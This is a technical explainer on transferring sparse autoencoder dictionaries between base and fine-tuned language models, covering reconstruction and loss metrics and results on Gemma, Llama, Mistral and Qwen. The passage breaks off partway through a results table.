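# Transferring sparse dictionaries between base and fine-tuned models

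## What a sparse dictionary is and why it might survive fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, so researchers also call it a dictionary. Many of the directions seem to correspond to things a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a grammatical role. This has made dictionaries a standard tool in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

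Each dictionary is trained on one version of a model. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it into a chat assistant, a programming model or a model that reasons at length before it answers. Transferring a dictionary means applying it, unchanged, to another version of the same model, either from base to fine-tuned or the other way.

### The residual stream and the equations

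A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that it is the only channel between earlier and later layers, so even a small error in rebuilding it can noticeably harm the model's predictions. Most tests of transfer use dictionaries trained on the residual stream.

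The residual vector in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 1,152 entries, and a single entry rarely represents a single concept. The working hypothesis is that the model represents far more features than the vector has dimensions, each as a direction in the vector space, and that only a few features are present at any one token. Researchers use an SAE to try to recover those directions without specifying them in advance.

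It has two parts. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary. A latent is one of these directions and the number in $f(x)$ that gives its strength on the current token. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $M$ numbers in $f(x)$ to zero. "Feature" is best kept for a concept that the model itself is thought to represent, since a latent may not match one.

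Training minimises a loss with two terms. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. A lower $\lambda$ lets the dictionary reconstruct activations more accurately, but it uses more latents per token, which makes the activations harder to interpret.

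Three variants recur in the transfer literature, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU dictionaries set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the latents' strengths (an L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking latents that ought to be strong.
- TopK dictionaries, which Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, study at length, keep the K largest values on each token and zero the rest.
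- JumpReLU dictionaries, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, zero every value below a learned threshold that is separate for each latent, and penalise L0 directly.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B with 16,000 to a million latents and a target L0 of 10 to 150.

### How a base model becomes a chat or reasoning model

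A base model only continues text. Developers usually turn it into a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model, by training it on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or another model prefer. Makers of code and mathematics models often continue the original next-word training on specialised text. Reasoning models come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or from training on reasoning written by another model. In each case, the developer starts from the trained weights of an existing model, rather than random ones, and changes them by gradient steps.

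### What a new dictionary costs

Transferring dictionaries is useful because training new ones for each fine-tuned model takes a lot of compute, at least when many are needed. Gemma Scope is a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary in it on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, and the main release contains more than 400. The whole effort took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

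The base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B have dictionaries at every layer, but for the chat versions, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries only on the 9B model, at three of its 42 layers. Anyone who wants to study another layer of that chat model must either train a new dictionary or borrow the base model's. Gemma Scope 2 closes this gap for Gemma 3, but its chat dictionaries are adjusted versions of the base ones, so they also rely on transfer. Most published fine-tuned models have no dictionary of their own.

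Applying the same dictionary before and after fine-tuning also lets researchers compare the two models latent by latent and reuse any labels people have already attached to the latents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) takes ready-made Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, fine-tunes that model further on four tasks, and treats any change in the latents as a real shift in the model's representations because the dictionary is fixed. This inference also assumes that the dictionary still fits the altered model. If it doesn't, some of the change in the latents comes from the poor fit.

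### Why separately trained models have different coordinates

The encoder takes the inner product of the model's activation with a fixed direction for each latent, and the latent becomes active when that product is large enough. So the dictionary still works after fine-tuning only if the model keeps its features along the same directions.

The transformer architecture does not guarantee that a dictionary will transfer, because two models can compute the same function in unrelated coordinates. If we apply any rotation $R$ of the residual space to everything the layers add to the stream, and the inverse rotation wherever a layer takes the stream as input, the model's outputs are unchanged (provided we first fold the gains of certain normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights). But every vector $x$ in the stream has become $Rx$, so a dictionary from the original model now computes $\sigma(W_{enc}Rx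 + b_{enc})$, which is close to meaningless when the rotation is large.

In practice the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated evidence that individual coordinates of trained models carry special significance. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately along each dimension. But even if two training runs both favour the coordinate axes, they need not put the same thing on the same axis.

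A model's random initial weights presumably determine which of many equivalent coordinate systems it ends up using. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and therefore from its coordinate system. Unless fine-tuning changes the weights a lot, a direction that represented a feature in the base model should still represent it afterwards. This is the whole argument for expecting transfer to work, and it implies that transfer between separately trained models should fail.

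McCann, an independent researcher, tested that second prediction in a preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), and gives a plainer account in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026). The research group EleutherAI has released nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and a residual vector of 512 entries, each copy trained from a different random seed. McCann trained dictionaries on the first copy, applied them to the other eight, and measured explained variance. A score of 1 is perfect reconstruction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a negative score is worse. Mean scores at seven sites in the network ranged from −2.11 to +0.75, and every site from the output of layer 2 onward had a negative mean.

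McCann then used one batch of activations to fit the rotation that best aligns a second copy's activations with the first copy's, a standard calculation called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. After this rotation, the same dictionary explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance. The fitted rotations looked random, since their distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99 and theory predicts 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

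A toy experiment in the same paper is more relevant to inheritance. McCann trained five copies of a tiny transformer on a bracket-matching task. All five had the same frozen input and output weights, but their interior weights started from different random values. The dictionary transferred perfectly at the input, where the copies were identical, but explained variance fell below zero at every interior site. Sharing input and output weights is therefore evidently not enough to make the copies represent information in the same coordinates in their interiors.

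These results call for caution because the Pythia dictionaries were trained on about 65,000 tokens, compared with billions for each Gemma Scope dictionary, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a large model. One finding also seems inconsistent with the rest. When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each copy and paired up their decoder directions without any rotation, the average best match at intermediate layers had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Randomly rotated directions in 512 dimensions should match far worse. McCann concludes that agreement between decoders is a poor predictor of transfer. A more mundane possibility is that dictionaries trained so briefly stay near their initial values, and match because they started out similar. Neither explanation changes the main result, which is that the unrotated dictionary failed.

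### When even the dimensions differ

Between models of different sizes a rotation won't do, because the residual vectors have different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead learn a pair of affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. One takes activations of the smaller model up to the larger, $h \mapsto P_\uparrow h + b_\uparrow$, and the other takes them back down with $P_\downarrow$ and $b_\downarrow$. Training asks each map to land close to the other model's real activations and asks the two maps to undo each other. A dictionary for the small model then converts into one for the large model by algebra alone:

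$$W_{enc}' = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \qquad b_{enc}' = W_{enc}\,b_\downarrow + b_{enc}$$

$$W_{dec}' = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \qquad b_{dec}' = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow$$

Chen and colleagues tried transferring dictionaries from smaller to larger models within three model families. The maps between models preserve a good deal of the information needed to predict the next token. Feeding mapped activations from GPT-2 small into the upper layers of GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 2.77 for the larger model running normally. The gap was wider from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, at 3.28 against 2.36. The converted dictionaries were better than random, but Chen and colleagues judged them certainly worse than dictionaries trained on the large model. This is partly because a dictionary from a smaller space can only detect and write directions within a subspace of the larger one. A converted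 dictionary is still useful as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, it cut the computation needed to reach high explained variance by 30 to 50%.

In the same equations, applying a base-model dictionary unchanged to a fine-tuned model amounts to assuming that $P_\uparrow$ and $P_\downarrow$ are both the identity matrix and that both shifts are zero.

### How far inheritance can be trusted

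That assumption can fail even within one training run. McCann also took a dictionary from an early checkpoint of a Pythia copy, at step 3,000, and applied it to the finished model at step 143,000. Explained variance at layer 3 was −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised it only to 0.73. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work. The case is also extreme, because almost all of the model's training took place between the two checkpoints. In the toy transformer, where the checkpoints were at steps 30,000 and 58,000, the unchanged dictionary still scored 0.90 to 0.95. Common ancestry helps, but the amount of training in between probably matters a great deal, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining.

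Evidence also comes from pruning, which deletes weights from a trained model and leaves the rest unchanged. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies the official Gemma 3 1B dictionary to pruned copies of that model and reports the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus explained variance. This fraction is 0.011 on the intact model and only 0.024 after the pruning method Wanda removes half the weights, choosing them by their size and the size of their inputs. Removing half the weights by size alone raises it to 0.077 and lowers L0 from 11.4 to 4.5, so many previously active latents no longer activate. A dictionary can evidently tolerate large changes to a model's weights, but how well it does so depends on which weights change.

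Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured a model's concepts. As a control, McCann fed the toy model's dictionaries random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Explained variance was still between 0.94 and 0.98, although these vectors contained no brackets or other concepts. Comparing when latents are active is a stricter test. On the Pythia copies, after the rotation had restored most of the reconstruction, the strength of a given latent on one copy correlated with its strength on another at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the site. Someone with a base model's dictionary and a fine-tuned model therefore needs to check separately whether the dictionary still reconstructs the activations and whether its latents still mean the same thing.

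## How to test a dictionary on another version of the model

To check whether a dictionary still reconstructs activations after fine-tuning, a tester runs text through the fine-tuned model, passes the activations from one layer through the dictionary and measures how far the output is from the original activations. Because a dictionary makes errors even on the model it was trained on, this score needs a reference, usually the score of a second dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model. Training this target-trained dictionary takes the most compute, since the other steps need only a few passes through the model.

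### Choosing the models, the layer and the text

It helps to look up how the fine-tuned model was made. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project from an AI safety course, applied a dictionary for the base version of Gemma 2B to a model fine-tuned on Python code. That model's developer had started from the chat version of Gemma, so two rounds of fine-tuning separated the model from the base version. Some developers also freeze part of the network during fine-tuning. If they freeze every layer before the point where the dictionary is applied, the activations there are identical in both models, so the dictionary transfers trivially.

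The test must apply the dictionary at the same point in both networks and should run both models on the same documents, cut to the same length, because a dictionary's performance varies with the text even without fine-tuning. Lieberum and colleagues tested their Gemma Scope dictionaries on different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that they did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual corpus. They also found that reconstruction error climbs steeply over the first few tokens of a document. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) found a milder increase at greater lengths with *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the dictionaries on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the error near the end of 8,192-token documents was 12% higher than on the training data.

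Chat models are used for conversations, so a tester will also want to know how well the dictionary works on those. But moving from a base model on web text to a chat model on conversations changes both the model and the text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects by adding a step in between. They tested dictionaries from six base models, first on the base model with web text, then on the base model with chat logs, and finally on the chat model with chat logs. The change of text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and the change of model added another 2–3% (they appear to mean percentage points). Without the middle step, they would have attributed the whole increase to fine-tuning, although most of it came from the change of text.

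The same problem affects the reference dictionary. Galichin and colleagues found that the transferred dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. But the reference dictionaries were trained on 0.5 billion tokens of chat logs, and the transferred ones on 2 billion tokens of web text, so the 9% isn't purely an effect of the model. Training text can matter a lot. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that dictionaries trained on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat with text from the Pile failed to find a sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the direction that governs whether the model refuses a harmful request. The paper proposes training a new dictionary for the same model on chat data.

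The cleanest reference dictionary is one trained with the same recipe and on the same text as the transferred dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues came close for Gemma 2 9B. They reused the pretraining documents on which they had trained their base dictionaries, and wrapped each one in the markers that Gemma's chat format puts before the user's message and the model's reply.

### Four combinations of dictionary and model

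Two models and two dictionaries give four combinations to test: each dictionary on its own model and on the other. It is more useful to compare the two dictionaries on the same model than to compare one dictionary's results across both models, which are much harder to interpret because the models differ in how much their activations vary and in how well they predict the text even without a dictionary.

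He and colleagues found that replacing the activations at layer 15 with a dictionary's reconstruction raised the base model's prediction loss by 0.162, but the chat model's by only 0.090. They warn that this doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better. The chat model's task may be more robust to the disturbance. All their dictionaries came from the base model, so they couldn't check this against a dictionary from the chat model.

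In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the dictionaries for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and used far fewer latents per token than those for base models, with each group measured on its own validation data. Yet the base-model dictionaries were far better at the project's task, detecting machine-generated text.

The two dictionaries should also have a similar L0, since activating more latents improves accuracy. A TopK dictionary's L0 stays at K on any model, but the L0 of a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary can shift on unfamiliar activations. L0 can also shift in the dictionaries from He and colleagues, who trained with TopK and then substituted a fixed threshold.

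A thorough tester trains several dictionaries for each model with different sparsity penalties, plots error against L0 for each model, and compares the curves at the same L0. Anyone with only one dictionary per model should report both L0 values and work out which dictionary the mismatch favours.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Let $\mu$ be the average activation over the test text, with $f(x)$ and $\hat{x}$ as before. Then

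$$L0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) has no upper limit, so explained variance can fall far below zero.

Some papers report only the numerator, the mean squared error. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that this error depends on scale and tends to grow in later layers, where activations have larger norms. It is therefore suitable for comparing two dictionaries on the same activations, but not for comparing layers or model families.

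Even "explained variance" is not always calculated the same way. He et al. divide by $\lVert x \rVert_2^2$, the squared length of the activation, rather than by the variance, as in the formula above. On average the squared length is the variance plus $\lVert \mu \rVert_2^2$, so their denominator is larger and their scores are higher. If $\lVert \mu \rVert_2^2$ equaled the variance, a dictionary with an FVU of 0.4 would have an explained variance of about 0.8 under their formula instead of 0.6. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those from the other work discussed here.

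*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* divides the reconstruction error by the error of guessing the average, but first rescales every activation to length one so that long activations count no more than short ones. Formulas can also differ within the same software. The evaluation output described in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) contains two explained-variance scores, one of them labelled as using an old, incorrect formula. A tester who compares a published score with their own should check that both use the same formula.

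A high FVU also leaves open what kind of error the dictionary makes. One possibility is that the reconstructions point the right way but have the wrong length. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this with the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \rVert_2^2$$

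A value of $\gamma$ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too short overall. The measure was introduced to study the shrinkage that L1 penalties cause, but it would also be informative in a transfer test. If $\gamma$ is close to 1 on the original model and well away from 1 on the fine-tuned one, part of the failure is an error in length, which can be corrected by multiplying the reconstructions by a constant.

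### Measuring the effect on predictions

FVU weights errors in every direction equally, but errors in some directions may change the model's output a lot while errors in others barely affect it. The second group of metrics is therefore based on the model's output. In a procedure called splicing, the tester runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, and then runs the remaining layers.

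Let $\mathrm{CE}(\cdot)$ be the average cross-entropy loss on the next token, meaning the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

$$\text{added loss} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ is the loss of the untouched model and $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ the loss when the activation is replaced by zeros. As *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out, the calculation takes three passes over the same text, one for each loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, defines loss recovered in the same way. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that is no better than zeros. Values outside that range are possible: a reconstruction can do more damage than zeros,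 and it can also happen to improve the model's predictions.

An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the splice. Cross-entropy compares the spliced model's predictions with the text, so the added loss falls if the splice happens to make them more accurate, but KL divergence still measures the change. This matters for chat models, which often predict ordinary web text less well than their base models do.

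Low added loss is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with ones whose decoder directions are random and frozen during training. The frozen versions matched the trained ones on cross-entropy loss and had similar KL divergence. Explained variance differed clearly in at least one comparison, where the trained dictionary reached 0.81 and two versions with frozen decoders reached 0.27 and 0.43.

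### Mistral-7B in both directions

In July 2024 researchers filled all four cells for two pairs of models, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, each with its chat version. The two Mistral dictionaries each had about 131,000 latents and were each trained on the residual stream entering layer 16, using 800 million tokens of the Pile. The test text also came from the Pile, without any chat formatting, so only the model changed between cells. The researchers left out activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the transferred dictionaries could not reconstruct.

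| Dictionary | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss without splice | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral chat | Mistral chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral base | Mistral chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Mistral base | Mistral base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Mistral chat | Mistral base | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 0.28 | 96.82% |
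| Qwen chat | Qwen chat | 27 | 76.1% | 2.99 | 0.43 | 95.75% |
| Qwen base | Qwen chat | 18 | 59.2% | 2.99 | 0.24 | 97.64% |
| Qwen base | Qwen base | 22 | 74.4% | 2.29 | 0.36 | 96.58% |
| Qwen chat | Qwen base | 44 | 69.9% | 2.29 | 0.38 | 96.47% |

Take the base dictionary on Mistral's chat model. The untouched model has a loss of 1.70, the splice raises it to 1.80, and zeroing the activation raises it to 10.37. Loss recovered is therefore

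$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%$$

The chat model's own dictionary recovers 99.01%, so the two are almost indistinguishable on this measure. But unexplained variance rises from 30.8% with the chat model's dictionary to 39.1% with the base dictionary, an increase of about a quarter. The difference would probably be larger at equal L0, because the transferred dictionary uses 25 more latents per token, which should have helped it.

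Loss recovered barely moves because zeroing is such a destructive baseline. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 16 wipes out everything the model has worked out about the text so far. The figure of 10.37 is in fact the natural logarithm of 32,000, the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, and so exactly the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. (Mistral's layers have no constant terms, so a stream of zeros stays zero all the way to the output.)

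Nearly any reconstruction scores well on loss recovered when the baseline is blind guessing. Here, one percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to 0.087 of added loss, about as much as the target-trained dictionary adds in total. A dictionary could recover 90% of the loss and still cut the probability of the correct token by more than half on a typical prediction.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes the same complaint about GPT-4. Its largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of the loss, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper favors reporting this equivalent compute, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the model's family, which most people testing someone else's model don't know. Added loss is more practical. For the Mistral chat model,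 it is 0.10 with the base dictionary and 0.08 with the chat dictionary. These figures are rounded, and the reported 99.01% implies that the second is nearer 0.09. An added loss of 0.10 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than it would without the dictionary.

Transfer from the chat model to the base model is clearly worse, so a good result in one direction doesn't guarantee one in the other. On the base model, the chat dictionary explains 52.6% of the variance, compared with 68.1% for the base model's own dictionary, and its added loss is 0.28 instead of 0.12. Here the L0 mismatch puts the transferred dictionary at a disadvantage, since it activates only 72 latents per token while the base dictionary activates 95, so some of the gap may come from sparsity. Loss recovered again reflects little of the damage, falling by less than two points while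 the added loss more than doubles.

### When the metrics disagree

On Mistral, the same dictionary is better by both kinds of metric, but this isn't true on the Qwen chat model. There, the transferred dictionary leaves 40.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 23.9% for the target-trained one, yet it adds less loss (0.24 against 0.43) and uses fewer active latents.

One possible explanation is that the base dictionary fails to reconstruct some of what chat training changed, and that losing those changes helps on web text. Chat training had raised Qwen's loss on the Pile from 2.29 to 2.99. The same researchers' results on user prompts from an instruction dataset fit this explanation, since splicing in the base dictionary lowered the chat model's loss from 4.20 to 3.69, a loss recovered of 104%. If the explanation is right, the low added loss is partly a sign of poor fidelity. KL divergence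 could test this, because it measures how far the predictions move from the chat model's own.

Differences of this size can also arise when the dictionaries have found the same features. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained dictionaries on squared error as usual, but for the last 25 million tokens also penalised the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions. This cut the added loss by 20–50%. Several other ways of making the correction gave similar gains, and combining them gave little more, which suggests that ordinary dictionaries share an error that is easy to remove. The transferred Qwen dictionary's added loss is 44% lower than that of the target-trained one, which is within the 20–50% range.

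The random seed used to train a dictionary also affects the results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares several dictionary variants, each trained from three seeds, and tests whether their ranking stays the same across seeds. The average rank correlation was 1.00 for explained variance, 0.87 for KL divergence, and 0.73 for cross-entropy loss. When a test uses a single dictionary per model, as the Qwen test did, a modest difference in added loss may disappear if the dictionaries are retrained with different seeds.

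So the Qwen result is no reason to think that the base dictionary suits the chat model better than the chat model's own. A tester who gets a similar result should trust explained variance as a measure of how much of the activation the dictionary captures, but should treat the ranking by added loss as unsettled until they have tried a second seed, measured KL divergence, and tested on some text of the kind the chat model was trained on.

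The more natural reading of the Mistral pattern, in which unexplained variance rises noticeably but added loss hardly changes, is that the dictionary misses something with little effect on the next token of this text. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar discrepancy with Gemma 2 and guessed that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of old features but also adds some new, chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing those features would raise FVU but have little effect on added loss. This guess should worry anyone who uses a base dictionary to find out what fine-tuning changed, because the dictionary could miss exactly what they are looking for even when added loss is small. The same result is less worrying for someone who only wants to follow a topic or language that the base model already represented.

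The opposite disagreement, a low FVU with a large added loss, suggests small errors in directions that the later layers are sensitive to. Given Karvonen's result, a short adjustment is worth trying before a full retraining. Agreement between the metrics isn't conclusive either. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a dictionary, which also applies to transferred dictionaries.

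## What the tests show for chat models, layer by layer

On a chat model, a dictionary from the base model usually disturbs the predictions about as little as a dictionary trained on the chat model itself, but it leaves more of the activation unexplained. The Mistral test showed this at one layer, on web text. Other studies made similar comparisons at more layers, on real conversations and on models from several developers. Their results mostly agree, except at the last layer, where two of the studies found that transfer fails.

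### Small added loss on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer on 1,024 replies that the chat version of Gemma 2 9B generated from a random sample of the data Google had used to fine-tune another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They reconstructed the activations on those replies with dictionaries from the base model and from the chat model. They had chat dictionaries at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the model's 42, each at several levels of sparsity, so they could compare curves of error against L0.

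The base dictionaries added almost as little loss as the chat dictionaries. The gap was wider on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), though they still did reasonably well. The comparison mostly isolates the difference between the two models, because the two sets of dictionaries were trained on text that differed only in the chat markers.

The FVU gap comes from something other than a change in the overall scale of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the chat model's activations to the base model's average norm, which would have fixed the problem if fine-tuning had only made all activations longer or shorter by the same factor. The dictionaries then used fewer latents, but the trade-off between L0 and error became very slightly worse.

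Splicing in the base dictionary sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' prompts. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning, which trains a chat model to write good replies but not to predict what the user will type. Added loss on prompts therefore measures damage to a skill that fine-tuning didn't train, so testers learn more from added loss on the replies.

Gemma 2 2B had no chat dictionaries, so Lieberum and colleagues could only report that the base dictionaries had a good FVU on user prompts. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to use the base dictionaries to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the chat version, so they spliced a Gemma Scope reconstruction into both versions of the model and measured the added loss on 409,000 tokens of web text. It was 0.8631 for the base model and 0.8860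 for the chat model.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that the dictionary transfers, and the difference of 0.023 is small. But an added loss of 0.86 means the model typically gives the correct token less than half the probability it gave before. The dictionary fits both models about equally badly on this measure, which supports transfer less strongly than two small losses would.

The Llama Scope paper, by He and colleagues, covers the most layers. It reports tests of 64 Llama Scope dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two at each of the model's 32 layers, one with about 32,000 latents and one with about 128,000. The text was 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Neither added loss nor L0 got markedly worse at any layer except layer 31, the last.

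This is good evidence that nothing dramatic happens between the first layer and the second-last, but weaker evidence that the dictionaries fit well, because He and colleagues had no chat dictionaries to compare them with. At layer 15, splicing disturbed the chat model less than the base model, but for the same reason, this isn't evidence of a better fit.

### How much of the cost comes from chat text

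The Llama test changed both the model, from base to chat, and the text, from pretraining data to conversations. Galichin and colleagues separated the two changes with the intermediate test described earlier, in which the base model is run on chat logs. They used six models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. For each, they trained TopK dictionaries on an early, a middle and a late layer of the base model, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Each of the 18 dictionaries had 65,536 latents and a K of 100.

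The base dictionaries lost about 5% from the change of text and another 2–3% from the change of model, for a total of 7–8%. The total loss was about the same at all three depths.

Galichin and colleagues don't say whether these percentages are percentage points of FVU or are relative to its starting value, and their main figure and appendix don't make this clear. The figure plots FVU itself, on axes that run to 0.35 for the early layers and 0.30 for the others. If a dictionary starts at an FVU of 0.20, a rise of 7.5 percentage points would bring it to 0.275, but a relative rise of 7.5% would bring it only to 0.215.

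Percentage points seem more likely, partly because they fit the older Mistral result, where the base dictionary left 8.3 percentage points more of the chat model's variance unexplained than the chat dictionary did. Galichin and colleagues found this gap to be about 9% in their models.

That gap also helps explain the loss from changing the text. The base dictionaries did 7–8% worse on the chat model with chat logs than on the base model with web text, and the chat dictionaries did about 9% better than the base dictionaries on those chat logs. So on average, the chat dictionaries reconstructed conversations slightly better than the base dictionaries reconstructed web text. Conversations are evidently no harder to reconstruct for a dictionary trained on them. The 5% loss comes from unfamiliar text, and training a base model's dictionary partly on conversations would probably remove some of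 it.

The 9% is a less reliable measure of how much fine-tuning hurts transfer, because the two sets of dictionaries were also trained differently. Training on chat logs helped the chat dictionaries, but their shorter training put them at a disadvantage. Galichin and colleagues point out that the chat dictionaries were still better in every setting, so the gap might have been wider if they had been trained for as long as the others.

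Their design leaves out a fourth combination, the chat model reading web text. The 2024 tests on Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B included it, and changing the model added more error there. With the text fixed, moving the base dictionary to the chat model raised the unexplained variance by 7.2 points on Mistral and 15.2 points on Qwen. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2–3%, because the dictionaries came from different training recipes and raw web text is unusual input for a chat model. Still, they suggest that the error added by changing the model varies a lot between models and isn't always smaller than the error added by changing the text.

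The Qwen2.5 models were an exception in the other direction, with base dictionaries that lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the substantial amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining, which they say makes the base and chat versions differ less than in other families.

This is a plausible reason why changing the model raised FVU so little. It explains less well why changing the text also had a small effect, because the Qwen2.5 dictionaries were trained on the same web text as the others. Perhaps a model that has seen many conversations represents them with features that it also uses for web text. Or a few directions may account for most of the variance in Qwen2.5's activations, in which case errors in the other directions would barely change FVU. Galichin and colleagues didn't test either idea. Transfer isn't easy for every Qwen model, since the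 base dictionary for the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B explained far less of the chat model's variance than the chat dictionary did.

For newer models, one way to avoid the error from moving a dictionary between models is to train it on the chat version from the start. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, covering every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. But they trained the dictionaries on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measured reconstruction on held-out pages from the same collection. If the results from Galichin and colleagues carry over to Qwen3, these dictionaries avoid the error from changing models but may still lose accuracy on conversations, which differ from their training text.

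### Results on the chat model's own replies

The researchers who tested Mistral and Qwen1.5 in 2024 also ran both chat models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They measured results separately for the users' prompts and the models' own replies, and again excluded activations with extreme norms. All four dictionaries had been trained on the Pile, so Alpaca was a new kind of text for the chat dictionaries as well as the base ones.

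| Chat model | Text | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Loss without splice | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Replies | Chat | 168 | 54.4% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | Replies | Base | 190 | 49.7% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompts | Chat | 95 | 62.6% | 3.25 | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompts | Base | 147 | 52.3% | 3.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Replies | Chat | 43 | 66.6% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
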